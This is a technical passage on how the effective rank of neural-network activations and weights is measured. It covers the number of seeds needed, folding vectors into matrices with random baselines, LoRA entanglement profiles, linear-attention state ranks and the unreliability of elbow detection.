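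The variant share is above zero even when the variants are equally good, because noise makes their average scores differ. Chanin simulated independent noise with the same design and found a share above 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20, and four of those measure basic properties of the SAE, such as its reconstruction error.

The threshold is too lenient for scores that depend heavily on the seed. The simulation treats all nine checkpoints of a run as independent, but a seed can raise or lower all of them together. If the seed were the only source of variation, the variants' three-seed averages would still differ, and the variant share would be about 0.25 by chance. RAVEL disentangle passes Chanin's threshold with a variant share of 0.25 and a seed share of 0.26. An F-test, which compares the variation between variants with what the seeds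 alone would produce, gives a ratio of about 3 × 0.25 / 0.26 = 2.9, below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level with four variants and three seeds.

The same problem would probably affect effective rank, because neighbouring checkpoints of one network have similar weights and therefore similar spectra. A safer test is to keep each run's checkpoints together, shuffle the twelve runs among the four variants many times, and count how often the variant share is at least as large as observed.

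The checkpoint share includes real progress during training as well as random fluctuation, so a score that improves steadily will have a large checkpoint share even if it is reliable. Effective rank often rises or falls during training, but comparing runs at the same checkpoint keeps that change from being mistaken for unreliability.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a researcher trains a network with several seeds and finds that the effective rank has a standard deviation of $s = 3$ between runs. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean over $n$ seeds is

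$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which widens the interval because $s$ is itself an estimate. With three seeds, $t$ is 4.30 and the margin is 4.30 × 3 / 1.73 = 7.5. With ten, $t$ is 2.26 and the margin is 2.1. Ignoring the uncertainty in $s$ and using the familiar 1.96 would give a margin of 3.4 for three seeds, less than half the correct one.

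To compare two training settings with $n$ seeds each, the difference between their means has to exceed

$$t_{2n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

to be significant at the 5% level. Chanin uses this formula for repeated measurements of SAEs, although the multipliers quoted there, about 1.6$s$ for three seeds and 1.0$s$ for five, are too small. The formula gives 2.3$s$ and 1.5$s$.

| Seeds per setting | Margin for one mean | Smallest significant difference between two settings | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
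|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±7.5 | 6.8 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 5 | ±3.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | ±2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | ±1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Three seeds are a poor basis for calling a measurement stable. As the last column shows, a standard deviation of 3 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.6 to 18.9.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference you want to detect. If two settings have true effective ranks of 50 and 54, and the standard deviation across seeds is 3, training each once would put them in the wrong order about one time in six. Ten seeds per setting would give a significant difference about 80% of the time. If the true values are 50 and 100, three seeds per setting are plenty.

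*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) reports effective ranks, averaged over five seeds, for a small vision network trained on unlabelled images with different combinations of training objectives. Its tables give the means but not the spread between seeds. One combination has a mean effective rank of 9.4 and another 87.5, out of a possible 256. This difference would be doubtful only if the standard deviation between seeds were above 50. But two ways of producing the network's training targets give 87.5 and 83.2, and this smaller difference is significant only if the standard deviation is below 3.

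A mean can also hide the fact that some runs collapsed and others didn't. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the effective rank as low for one combination without any safeguard against collapse, but their table gives a mean of 164.5, among the highest in that comparison. The table or the text could be wrong, or the mean could combine some collapsed runs with others that had a very high effective rank. The five individual values would show which explanation is right.

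When some runs collapse, the t-based margins no longer apply, and the main question is how often collapse happens. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance of seeing no collapsed runs with three seeds and a 35% chance with ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 29 seeds. Plotting every run's effective rank and spectrum reveals collapsed runs. It also preserves sharp drops that an average would blur if they fall at different places in different runs.

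A single new run can differ from the published mean by much more than the mean's margin of error. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 3, the 95% margin for the mean is ±2.1, but the 95% range for the next run is ±7.1. So someone who retrains the network once and gets a value 6 below the published mean has not contradicted it.

These figures reflect only the random choices that varied between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so their spread comes from starting weights alone, and varying the data order could increase it. The inputs used for measurement should stay the same across runs, so that differences between samples don't add to the spread between seeds.

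Repeating every configuration often takes too much compute, but repeating one or two still gives an estimate of the spread across seeds. Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 training runs took about 3,000 GPU hours, or 28 hours each on average. Nine more seeds for one average configuration would have added about 250 hours, or 8%. The spread may differ between settings, especially near the point where networks start to collapse, so the repeated configurations should include those the main comparison depends on.

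## Folding one vector into different matrices

A layer's activations for a single input form one row, which has a rank of at most 1. To get a more informative number from a single input, a researcher can fold the row into a matrix, for example by cutting 768 activations into 24 rows of 32, and compute the effective rank of that matrix. This tests whether the vector splits into simpler parts, not how many directions the layer uses across inputs. The result also depends on the matrix's shape and the order of its entries, and there is rarely a reason to prefer one choice over another for a hidden layer.

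### Three ranks from the same sixteen entries

If a vector with 16 entries has ones in positions 1, 6, 11 and 16 and zeros elsewhere, filling a 4 × 4 matrix row by row puts the ones on the diagonal, so the rank is 4. Filling a 2 × 8 matrix in the same order puts two ones in each row, all in different columns, so the rank is 2. If we first move the ones to the front of the vector, they fill the top row of the 4 × 4 matrix and the rank is 1.

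| Arrangement | Non-zero singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, 4 × 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Original order, 2 × 8 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2 |
| Ones first, 4 × 4 | 2 | 1 |

The choice of formula can't explain these differences. Within each arrangement the non-zero singular values are equal, so the threshold-free formulas all give the exact rank. The total energy is also 4 in every arrangement, because folding moves the entries without changing their values.

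### Testing whether a vector has two parts

The idea of folding a vector comes from quantum physics. Suppose system A has $m$ possible states and system B has $n$. Physicists describe the pair with $mn$ numbers, one for each combination of states. If the systems are independent of each other, the number for combination $(i, j)$ is a product $a_i b_j$. Arranging the numbers in a matrix with a row for each state of A and a column for each state of B then gives a matrix of rank 1. If the systems are entangled, the rank is higher, and the singular value decomposition writes the vector as a sum of products:

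$$v_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_{ik} \, w_{jk}$$

Physicists call this the Schmidt decomposition (Dahlsten, 2025, *Page Curve of average subsystem entropy*). To measure entanglement, they divide the squared singular values by their sum and take the Shannon entropy of the result. The exponential of this entropy is the entropy effective rank computed on squared singular values.

A network could have the same kind of structure. For example, a layer could have six units, one for each combination of two shapes and three colours, with each activation equal to a shape score times a colour score. If the shape scores are 1 and 2 and the colour scores are 3, 0 and 1, the activations are (3, 0, 1, 6, 0, 2). Folding them into a 2 × 3 matrix gives rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). This matrix has rank 1, which shows that shape and colour are scored separately. Folding the same activations into a 3 × 2 matrix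 gives rank 2 and a participation ratio of 1.41. We can use this test here only because we know which combination each unit represents.

### How shape and rotation determine the result

A matrix's rank can't exceed the length of its smaller side. A vector of 768 entries can be folded into nine shapes, from 1 × 768 to 24 × 32, not counting height and width swapped, so the highest possible effective rank ranges from 1 to 24 depending on the shape. A vector of 769 entries can only form a single row or column, because 769 is prime.

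Within a given shape, the result depends on the choice of axes. If $v$ and $w$ are two different vectors of the same length and $u = v - w$, the matrix

$$Q = I - \frac{2\,uu^\top}{u^\top u}$$

turns $v$ into $w$. It is a reflection, and flipping one further axis at right angles to $w$ makes it a rotation. We can choose $w$ freely, as long as its length is right. If all its energy is in one entry, its folded matrix has rank 1. If its energy is spread equally over the $m$ diagonal entries of an $m \times n$ matrix (with $m$ no larger than $n$), the folded matrix has $m$ equal singular values and every threshold-free formula gives $m$. So some rotation takes any non-zero vector to the lowest possible effective rank and another takes it to the highest. Rotating gradually from one to the other passes through every value in between.

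Thirring, Bertlmann and colleagues (2011) prove the quantum version in *Entanglement or separability*. Any pure state (one described by a single vector) is a product under one division of the whole into two parts and maximally entangled under another. They conclude that entanglement only has meaning relative to a chosen division.

Rotating a layer's units can change the effective rank of a folded vector, although, as shown earlier, it doesn't change that of a representation matrix. In a representation matrix, the units are the columns, so the rotation doesn't mix the rows. In a folded vector, the units supply both the rows and the columns, and a general rotation mixes the two. Rotating only among the rows, or only among the columns, still preserves the effective rank. For a 24 × 32 fold, these rank-preserving rotations have 276 + 496 = 772 adjustable angles, compared with 294,528 for rotations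 of all 768 units.

Physicists can usually justify how they divide a system into A and B. If two particles travel to different laboratories, for example, the experiment itself determines the division. Folding can then answer a real question. In *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) tested whether a physics-style model of handwritten digits had simply learned the sum of its training images, after encoding each image as a quantum state with one two-level system per pixel. They split the sum between the top and bottom halves of the picture. This split was justified because it matched both the picture and the model, which had only one link between the halves. That link could carry at most 120 terms of the Schmidt decomposition, but the singular values of the sum were nearly equal, so no small number of terms could approximate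 it. They concluded that the model had learned something else.

### Hidden units have no natural order

The order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so two training seeds could produce networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order of 16 units. For one input, the folded activations could then have rank 4 in the first network and rank 1 in the second, as in the opening example. The two networks' ordinary representation matrices would still have identical singular values.

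Comparing folded vectors across seeds therefore requires putting the units of both networks in the same order. One option is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair each unit in the first with a strongly correlated unit in the second. The shared order is still arbitrary, because it comes from the first network. Matching can make a difference in effective rank between seeds interpretable, but it doesn't make either value meaningful by itself. It also works poorly for signals spread over several units.

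Attention layers come closer to having a natural fold. In GPT-2, each of an attention layer's 12 heads computes 64 numbers per token, and the network joins the results into a vector of 768. A 12 × 64 fold gives each head its own row. But the columns still have no common meaning, because the fifth number in one head has no particular relation to the fifth number in another. Rotating each head's 64 numbers separately and undoing the rotations in the next weight matrix would leave the network's output unchanged. For a given input, suitable rotations could make all 12 rows parallel, which gives rank 1, or put them all at right angles to each other, which gives rank 12 (if no row is zero). Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different effective ranks under this fold.

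No published study appears to have tested how much the effective rank of a folded activation vector changes with the matrix shape, the order of the entries or the random seed. The closest studies fold weights or input data, or measure arrays that are already matrices in the architecture.

### What a random vector gives

Because the shape limits the effective rank, a folded vector needs a baseline. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, worked out the average entropy for a vector that points in a random direction. For an $m \times n$ fold with $m$ no larger than $n$, and both large, it is approximately

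$$\ln m - \frac{m}{2n}$$

The exponential, $m\,e^{-m/(2n)}$, is the baseline for the entropy effective rank on squared values. Page also conjectured an exact formula, which Sen proved in a paper also called *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*. The table gives the approximate baseline for 768 random entries.

| Fold | Highest possible | Random vector | Random as share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 192 | 4 | 4.0 | 99% |
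| 6 × 128 | 6 | 5.9 | 98% |
| 8 × 96 | 8 | 7.7 | 96% |
| 12 × 64 | 12 | 10.9 | 91% |
| 16 × 48 | 16 | 13.5 | 85% |
| 24 × 32 | 24 | 16.5 | 69% |

The share is close to 100% for long, thin matrices because a few random rows with many entries each are almost at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length. As the matrix gets closer to square, chance overlaps between rows make the singular values less equal.

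Readers need to know a matrix's shape to interpret its effective rank. For example, an effective rank of 10.5 is 96% of the random baseline in a 12 × 64 fold, so it shows little sign of structure. In a 24 × 32 fold, the same value is 64% of the baseline, and a random vector would be very unlikely to give a value that low.

Page cites an earlier result by Lubkin that the average reciprocal of the participation ratio is $(m+n)/(mn+1)$, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 13.7 for a 24 × 32 fold. This is almost exactly the parallel-resistor rule that Chun and colleagues found for small samples, with the fold's height and width replacing the numbers of inputs and units.

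Page's average is taken over complex vectors, as quantum physics requires, but activations are real. *Quantum chaos, random matrix theory, and statistical mechanics in two dimensions* argues that the average entropy is the same for real vectors because the singular values have the same average density. This holds for large matrices. For the shapes in the table, a second-order estimate puts the real baseline less than 2% below the complex one.

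Mixing up the base of the logarithm is an easier mistake to make. Page uses natural logarithms, but many papers measure entropy in bits, with logarithms to base 2. The random 24 × 32 fold has an entropy of 2.80 in natural units and 4.04 in bits, so its effective rank of 16.5 is $e^{2.80}$ or $2^{4.04}$. Computing $e^{4.04}$ instead gives 57, more than twice the maximum of 24 for a matrix of this shape.

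### Shuffling the entries

Page's baseline assumes that no entry dominates and that positive and negative values are equally likely, which often isn't true of activations. If one unit holds 90% of a vector's energy, the effective rank of a 24 × 32 fold is below 2 however the units are ordered. ReLU also gives the entries a shared positive offset, which lowers the baseline at 24 × 32 from 16.5 to roughly 11 for 768 independent outputs with normally distributed inputs. Compared with Page's baseline, a measured value of 11 could then be mistaken for evidence of structure in the order of the units.

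Shuffling the vector's entries gives a fairer baseline because it keeps their values and changes only their order. The researcher randomly reorders the entries, folds them into the same shape and computes the effective rank, then repeats this about a thousand times. If the original order gives an effective rank well inside the range of the shuffled ones, folding has revealed no structure that depends on the order.

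In the 16-entry example we can count every case instead of sampling. Four ones can occupy a 4 × 4 matrix in 1,820 ways:

| Rank | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 888 | 48.8% |
| 3 | 864 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 24 | 1.3% |

The diagonal arrangement is unusual, since a random order gives rank 4 only 1.3% of the time. If the researcher had a reason to expect this order before looking at the activations, the result would be some evidence of structure. If the order is just the numbering of the units, the result is more likely to be a coincidence, especially if the researcher tried several shapes.

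If a vector has two-part structure, shuffling its entries before folding can raise the effective rank substantially. Suppose half of a vector's energy comes from a product pattern $a_i b_j$, where each factor is +1 or −1 at random, and the other half is noise. Folded into a 24 × 32 matrix in its original order, the vector has an effective rank of about 7. Shuffling raises it to about 16.

All inputs to a layer share one ordering of the units, so a shuffle should apply the same new order to every input. Otherwise, a coincidence in the numbering that affects every input would be counted as independent evidence from each one. The test should compare the average effective rank across inputs in the original order with the averages under many alternative orders.

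Searching for an order that gives a low effective rank can find one even where there is no structure. If we sort 768 random numbers by size and fold them into a 24 × 32 matrix, the entries within each row are nearly equal, and the participation ratio drops from about 13.7 to about 1.03. A researcher who searches for an order should therefore choose it on one set of inputs and measure the effective rank on another. Such a search can still be useful. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023) argues that networks that combine neighbouring features first need data with low entanglement across certain fixed cuts. Rearranging the input features to lower this entanglement significantly improved accuracy on several datasets.

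### Weight updates cut at every position

The most detailed study of how a fold affects the result deals with weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, examined how fine-tuning changes the matrices that compute queries and values in a model's attention layers. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds an update of the form

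$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the update has rank at most $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the update's scale. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with $r = 256$, $\alpha = 16$ and 5,000 training examples.

The model's query matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Chen and colleagues flatten the update into a single vector of about 4.2 million entries, row after row. The position of each entry takes 22 binary digits, of which the first 11 give its original row and the last 11 its original column. They then cut the digits at each of the 21 possible places, and each cut folds the same vector into a different matrix. A cut after the first digit gives a matrix with 2 rows, a cut after the second gives 4 rows, and so on. They compute the entropy of each matrix's squared singular values and call the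 resulting curve an entanglement profile. They use "entanglement" only in its mathematical sense and stress that nothing in the model is a quantum system.

The entropy generally rises from both ends towards the middle, partly because the maximum possible rank is highest for a square matrix. But it dips near the cut after digit 11, and Chen and colleagues call this dip the entanglement valley. Cutting there restores the original matrix, with outputs as rows and inputs as columns. For LoRA, the rank of this matrix is at most 256, so the entropy is at most $\ln 256$ and the effective rank at most 256. A random matrix with the same dimensions would have an effective rank of about 1,242.

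The other cuts largely miss the low rank because they no longer separate rows from columns. A rank-1 matrix with 16 entries shows how. Let each entry be the product of a row factor and a column factor, with both sets of factors equal to (1, 1, 1, −1):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the 4 × 4 matrix is refolded as 2 × 8, the first new row joins original rows 1 and 2, which are equal, and the second joins rows 3 and 4, which are opposites. The new rows are orthogonal and equal in length, so the effective rank is 2. It is also 2 when the matrix is refolded as 8 × 2. The original matrix has rank 1, but in both of these other shapes its effective rank is the highest the shape allows.

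The same reasoning gives an exact limit for larger matrices. Each step away from the row–column cut joins twice as many original rows, or splits each row into twice as many pieces, and this at most doubles the rank. After $d$ steps the rank is at most $2^d r$, or the smaller side of the fold if that is lower. For the query matrix, this gives:

| Fold | Limit from shape alone | Limit for rank 256 | Limit for rank 16 |
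|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 2,048 | 256 | 16 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 | 32 |
| 512 × 8,192 | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| 256 × 16,384 | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| 128 × 32,768 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

At rank 256, the low-rank structure lowers the limit only at the row–column cut and one step to either side. At rank 16, it lowers the limit up to three steps to either side. Chen and colleagues prove the limit at the row–column cut but give only a heuristic argument that the entropy is higher elsewhere. Their argument covers cuts well after digit $\log_2 r$ and well before digit 11. Almost no cuts qualify when $r = 256$, because $\log_2 r$ is then 8. They also assume that $A$ and $B$ both start out random, whereas LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero. The limits in the table hold for any $A$ and $B$.

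Full fine-tuning also produces a dip at the row–column cut, so a dip there doesn't prove that someone used LoRA. Full fine-tuning updates have no built-in limit on rank, so their dip must come from uneven singular values. During full fine-tuning the dip became shallower, and in the value matrix it almost disappeared. With LoRA at $\alpha = 16$, the dip deepened. At $\alpha = 256$, it deepened less in the query matrix and became shallower in the value matrix.

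The profile is also a poor indicator of how well the model performs. Test loss was about the same for $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 64$, even though the entropy at the middle cut depends on $\alpha$. After one training step, this entropy rose with the permitted rank $r$, but after 1,000 steps it levelled off beyond a moderate rank, so training didn't make full use of the extra directions.

The measure that Chen and colleagues call "basis-independent" depends on how the model numbers its units, because the numbering determines how each cut groups them. At any one cut, rotations within the rows or within the columns leave the entropy unchanged. Renumbering the inputs also leaves the value at the row–column cut unchanged, but it can change the value at a cut after digit 12, which separates the first 1,024 inputs from the last 1,024. When a dimension isn't a power of two, the available cuts also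 depend on the order of its prime factors. Chen and colleagues list small factors first, so a vector of 768 entries gives eight twos and then a three, and the sweep includes a 64 × 12 fold but not the 12 × 64 fold that would match GPT-2's heads.

These results are for weights, which are the same for every input, so they don't show how a folded activation vector would behave. Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ for attention matrices, which do depend on the input. An attention matrix records how much each token draws on the tokens before it, so it already has rows and columns, both in text order. Its entropy stayed far below the maximum and barely changed with the training step or with moderate changes in $\alpha$. The low entropy comes partly from the mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones and so fills almost half the matrix with zeros. Without the mask, the entropy rose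 substantially in some heads and hardly changed in others.

### Image positions as rows or columns

Even with many inputs, a researcher may have to choose a fold. A layer of an image network typically computes a set of numbers, called channels, at every position on a grid. With 1,960 images, 256 channels and a 14 × 14 grid, the activations form a three-way array of images, positions and channels. There are at least three ways to turn it into a representation matrix:

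- positions as extra rows: 384,160 rows and 256 columns
- positions as extra columns: 1,960 rows and 50,176 columns
- averaging over positions: 1,960 rows and 256 columns

Suppose every image contains the same object, with ten images for each of the 196 positions. The object produces the same channel pattern wherever it appears, and all other positions are zero. With positions as rows, all the non-zero rows are identical, so the uncentred effective rank is 1. With positions as columns, the object activates a different set of columns at each position, so the effective rank is 196. Averaging over positions removes the location and gives 1 again.

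The opposite can happen too. Suppose every image shows the same scene at a different brightness, and each of the scene's 196 positions activates a different channel with equal strength. The effective rank is 1 with positions as columns, because all images are multiples of one vector, but 196 with positions as rows, because each position has a different channel pattern.

With positions as rows, effective rank measures the variety of local patterns, regardless of where they occur, while with positions as columns it measures the variety of whole images, including how their parts are arranged. Values from the two layouts therefore shouldn't be compared, although both folds have a clear meaning because they follow the grid of positions, whereas the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Neighbouring positions tend to be similar, as do tokens from the same text, so the 384,160 rows are far from independent.

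### Tokens from one prompt or many

The same issue arises in language models, with tokens in place of positions. A researcher can pool the tokens from all prompts into one tall matrix, or compute an effective rank for each prompt and average the results.

Suppose there are 100 prompts, and the tokens of each vary equally along five directions. If all prompts use the same five, the average effective rank per prompt and the pooled effective rank are both 5. If each prompt has its own five, equally strong and at right angles to all the others, the average is still 5 but the pooled value is 500. The average is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure whether prompts share directions. However, the pooled value would also be 500 if every prompt varied equally along all 500 directions.

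Prompt length also affects the two methods differently. When each prompt is measured separately, a 20-token prompt can't have an effective rank above 20, so longer prompts can have higher values for that reason alone. In the pooled matrix, longer prompts contribute more rows, so they influence the result more. Using the same number of tokens from each prompt avoids both effects, although each prompt's effective rank still can't exceed that number.

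One can also join all the tokens of a prompt into one long row, as with image positions. But the tenth token of every prompt then occupies the same columns, which makes sense only if the prompts follow a common template.

### States that are already matrices

Some architectures remove the need to choose a fold. Standard attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention compresses them into a matrix of fixed size, called the state. In the simplest version, the state after token $t$ is

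$$S(t) = S(t-1) + k_t v_t^\top$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value. To read from this memory, the model multiplies the state by a query vector. The rows of $S$ therefore correspond to the coordinates of keys and queries, and the columns to the coordinates of values. A different fold would no longer describe the operation that the model performs.

The effective rank of this state also stays the same under changes of axes that would change the effective rank of a folded vector. Rotating the keys and queries together rotates the state's rows, and rotating the values rotates its columns. Neither rotation changes the singular values, and neither does renumbering the coordinates.

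Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, measured these states in Qwen3-Next, a language model from Alibaba whose states are 128 × 128 matrices. Each token adds a matrix of rank 1, so after $t$ tokens the rank is at most $t$ or 128, whichever is smaller. In one group of heads, the effective rank rose quickly towards this limit, and in the other it stayed close to zero. In most layers, the ranking of heads by effective rank early in a text correlated above 0.90 with their ranking later on, and the same heads had high or low effective ranks on ordinary text, code and mathematical papers. But inputs that repeated the same tokens in a loop made the effective rank oscillate well below its usual level.

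Sun and colleagues found that the model's reasoning depended on the heads with low effective rank, while many heads with high effective rank were redundant. A pruning method based on both the rank and the overall size of the states cut memory use by 38.9% and largely preserved accuracy.

Even with a fixed shape, researchers still have to choose a formula and threshold. Sun and colleagues use the cut-off rank at $10^{-4}$ of the largest singular value, and another threshold could move the two groups closer together or further apart. But the architecture avoids the variation that flattening and refolding the states would add. By the doubling rule for weight updates, a state of rank 4 could have rank 8 when refolded to 64 × 256, and rank 16, the maximum for that shape, when refolded to 16 × 1,024.

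## Finding where a curve bends

Chen and colleagues found a dip at the row–column cut, and Fu and colleagues found one at GPT-2's layer 3. Both findings concern where a curve changes as well as how high or low it is. A curve's bend location, also called an elbow or knee, is the position on the horizontal axis where its slope seems to change. This location can be much less reliable than the curve's values. Most methods give a location even when the curve is perfectly smooth, and that location then depends on how much of the curve the researcher plots and on the scale of the axes.

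Researchers look for bends in three kinds of curve. A bend in a spectrum should separate the directions that matter from the rest, so its location is a kind of effective rank. A bend in effective rank plotted over training steps or layers suggests that the network has begun to learn or process its inputs differently. A bend in effective rank plotted against the position where the researcher cuts a vector suggests that two parts of the vector meet there.

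### An elbow in a smooth spectrum

Suppose the $k$-th singular value of a matrix is $1/k$, so the spectrum is 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and so on, and we plot the first $K$ values. To place the elbow, we draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and find the point farthest below it. Morgado, Martino and San Millán-Castillo (2022), in *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components*, define the elbow in this way. The line falls by $1/K$ at each step, so the gap between the line and the curve is

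$$1 - \frac{k-1}{K} - \frac{1}{k}$$

This gap is largest at $k = \sqrt{K}$, so the elbow is at 4 if we plot 16 values, at 10 if we plot 100 and at 20 if we plot 400. The curve is the same in all three plots and has no distinctive feature at any of these points. For a 768-unit layer with this spectrum, the elbow would be at 28 using the full spectrum and at 10 using the first 100 values.

This happens because the rule is equivalent to minimising the height of the curve plus a fixed penalty for each direction kept, as Morgado and colleagues prove. The penalty is the curve's total drop divided by the number of steps plotted. Plotting more values lowers the penalty, so the rule keeps more directions. In the example, keeping one more direction lowers the curve by about $1/k^2$ and adds a penalty of $1/K$, and the two are equal at $k = \sqrt{K}$.

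The elbow also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Many researchers plot squared singular values or use a logarithmic axis, and each choice gives a different elbow for the same matrix:

| Values plotted | Squared values | Values | Logarithm of values | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 22 | none |
| 400 | 9 | 20 | 67 | none |

When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow. But stretching an axis by a constant factor doesn't move the elbow under this rule, though it may change where a person sees one.

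Spectra of this kind are common in language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) reports that the eigenvalues of activation covariance matrices follow a power law, with the $i$-th eigenvalue proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$. Every power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the example has $\alpha = 2$.

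A curve that decays faster has the same problem in a milder form. Martino, Morgado and San Millán Castillo (2026), in *An index of effective number of variables for uncertainty and reliability analysis*, applied the farthest-point rule to $e^{-0.1k}$, which falls by about 10% at each step. The elbow was at 8 when they plotted the curve up to $K = 20$, at 16 for $K = 50$, at 39 for $K = 500$ and at 62 for $K = 5{,}000$. The elbow still grows without limit, but with the logarithm of $K$ instead of its square root.

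Martino and colleagues propose replacing the elbow with an index based on the area under the curve. If $V(k)$ is the height of the curve after subtracting its lowest value, with $k$ counted from 0 to $K$, the index is

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{V(k)}{V(0)}$$

For the exponential curve, the index is 13.8, 19.3, 20.0 and 20.0 at the same four values of $K$, so it settles. They state that this happens for any falling curve that levels off, but the area under the curve also has to be finite. For the $1/k$ spectrum, the area keeps growing as values are added, and the index is 4.1 for 16 values, 7.5 for 100 and 10.2 for 400. For squared singular values that fall almost to zero, the index is twice the stable rank, minus one. It therefore summarises the size of the spectrum relative to its first value and doesn't locate a bend.

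### Clear elbows in the wrong place

Even a real, visible elbow in a spectrum can give a poor count of the useful directions. Perry (2009), in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, tested Cattell's scree plot, a graph of the squared singular values in order. Cattell advised keeping the directions up to the elbow.

Perry built a 100 × 100 matrix from 20 hidden factors plus random noise with variance 1. The factors' squared strengths ran from 5.0 down to 0.25 in equal steps. Because the data were simulated, Perry could find the best place to cut by comparing each reconstruction with the noise-free matrix. The elbow was hard to place by eye, but one candidate was fairly close to the best cut.

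Adding three stronger factors, with squared strengths of 20, 15 and 10, produced a clear elbow at the fourth value. Cutting there gave a squared error about 25% above the minimum summed over all entries, and about 50% above it along the worst direction. Perry's theory for large square matrices implies that a factor improves the reconstruction if its squared strength is above 3, so the best cut keeps 11 factors. The elbow correctly marks the end of the strong group, but cutting there discards seven weaker factors that would improve the reconstruction.

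*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) compares automatic elbow detectors on a different kind of curve. The k-means algorithm divides data points into $k$ clusters. Its error is the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre, which falls as $k$ grows. Researchers often choose $k$ at the elbow of this error curve. The detector in the software library pyclustering uses the curve's distance from the line joining its ends. The table shows this detector's results when the largest $k$ on the curve was 10 or 25 (50 or 100 for the data with many clusters).

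| Data | Clusters in the data | Elbow, shorter curve | Elbow, longer curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate clusters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three overlapping clusters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Many clusters | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Evenly spread points | none | 4 | 5 |
| One normal distribution | 1 | 4 | 6 |

For points spread evenly in a plane, the k-means error should fall roughly as $1/k$. As in the $1/k$ example, the elbow should then be near $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ for the shorter curve and $\sqrt{25} = 5$ for the longer one. The detector found elbows at 4 and 5, close to these predictions, so these elbows mostly reflect the length of the curve.

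Other detectors sometimes did better. One estimated 23 clusters at both curve lengths for the data with 25, but all the elbow-based methods found several clusters in the evenly spread points. Schubert argues that a sound method should subtract the decline that unstructured data would show, give the same answer when the curve gets longer, and be able to report that there is nothing to find. These requirements apply equally to spectra. The noise-based thresholds discussed earlier meet the first requirement, though activations violate many of their assumptions.

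### Spectra with a real gap

Elbows work much better when the spectrum has a wide gap. Suppose the first ten singular values are 1 and all the others are 0.01. The farthest point from the line is the eleventh value, whether we plot 20 values, 100 or 400. That value belongs to the first weak direction, so the number of strong directions is one less than the elbow's position, or ten. Authors who use this rule should say whether their count includes the elbow.

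Published evidence supports this. Perry cites a simulation study by Jackson in which the elbow was a reasonable guide when the hidden factors stood out clearly from the noise. Every detector in Schubert's comparison found the three separate clusters at both curve lengths. Morgado and colleagues recovered the correct number of clusters, five, from a curve that ran to about 50.

An easy test is therefore to halve and double the number of plotted values. If the elbow stays where it was, there may be a gap. If it moves steadily, its location reflects how many values were plotted. Reporting the elbow's depth also helps. Martino and colleagues show four curves, each made of two straight lines that meet at 14. Their detector places the elbow at 14 in all four, but the share of the total drop that occurs before it is 100%, 87%, 67% and 50%.

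### Bends caused by the matrix's shape

The third kind of curve, effective rank against cut position, bends even for random vectors. If we cut a vector of 1,024 entries at each binary digit in turn, as Chen and colleagues did with weight updates, the highest possible rank doubles with each cut up to the middle one, then halves with each cut after it.

| Cut after digit | Matrix | Highest possible | Random vector |
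|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 512 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 × 256 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 × 128 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 16 × 64 | 16 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 64 × 16 | 16 | 14.1 |
| 7 | 128 × 8 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 256 × 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 512 × 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The last column gives the entropy effective rank on squared values for a random vector, calculated from Page's baseline formula. It peaks sharply at the middle cut, although a random vector isn't divided into parts there. A researcher who saw only this curve could conclude that the network organises its activations into two halves.

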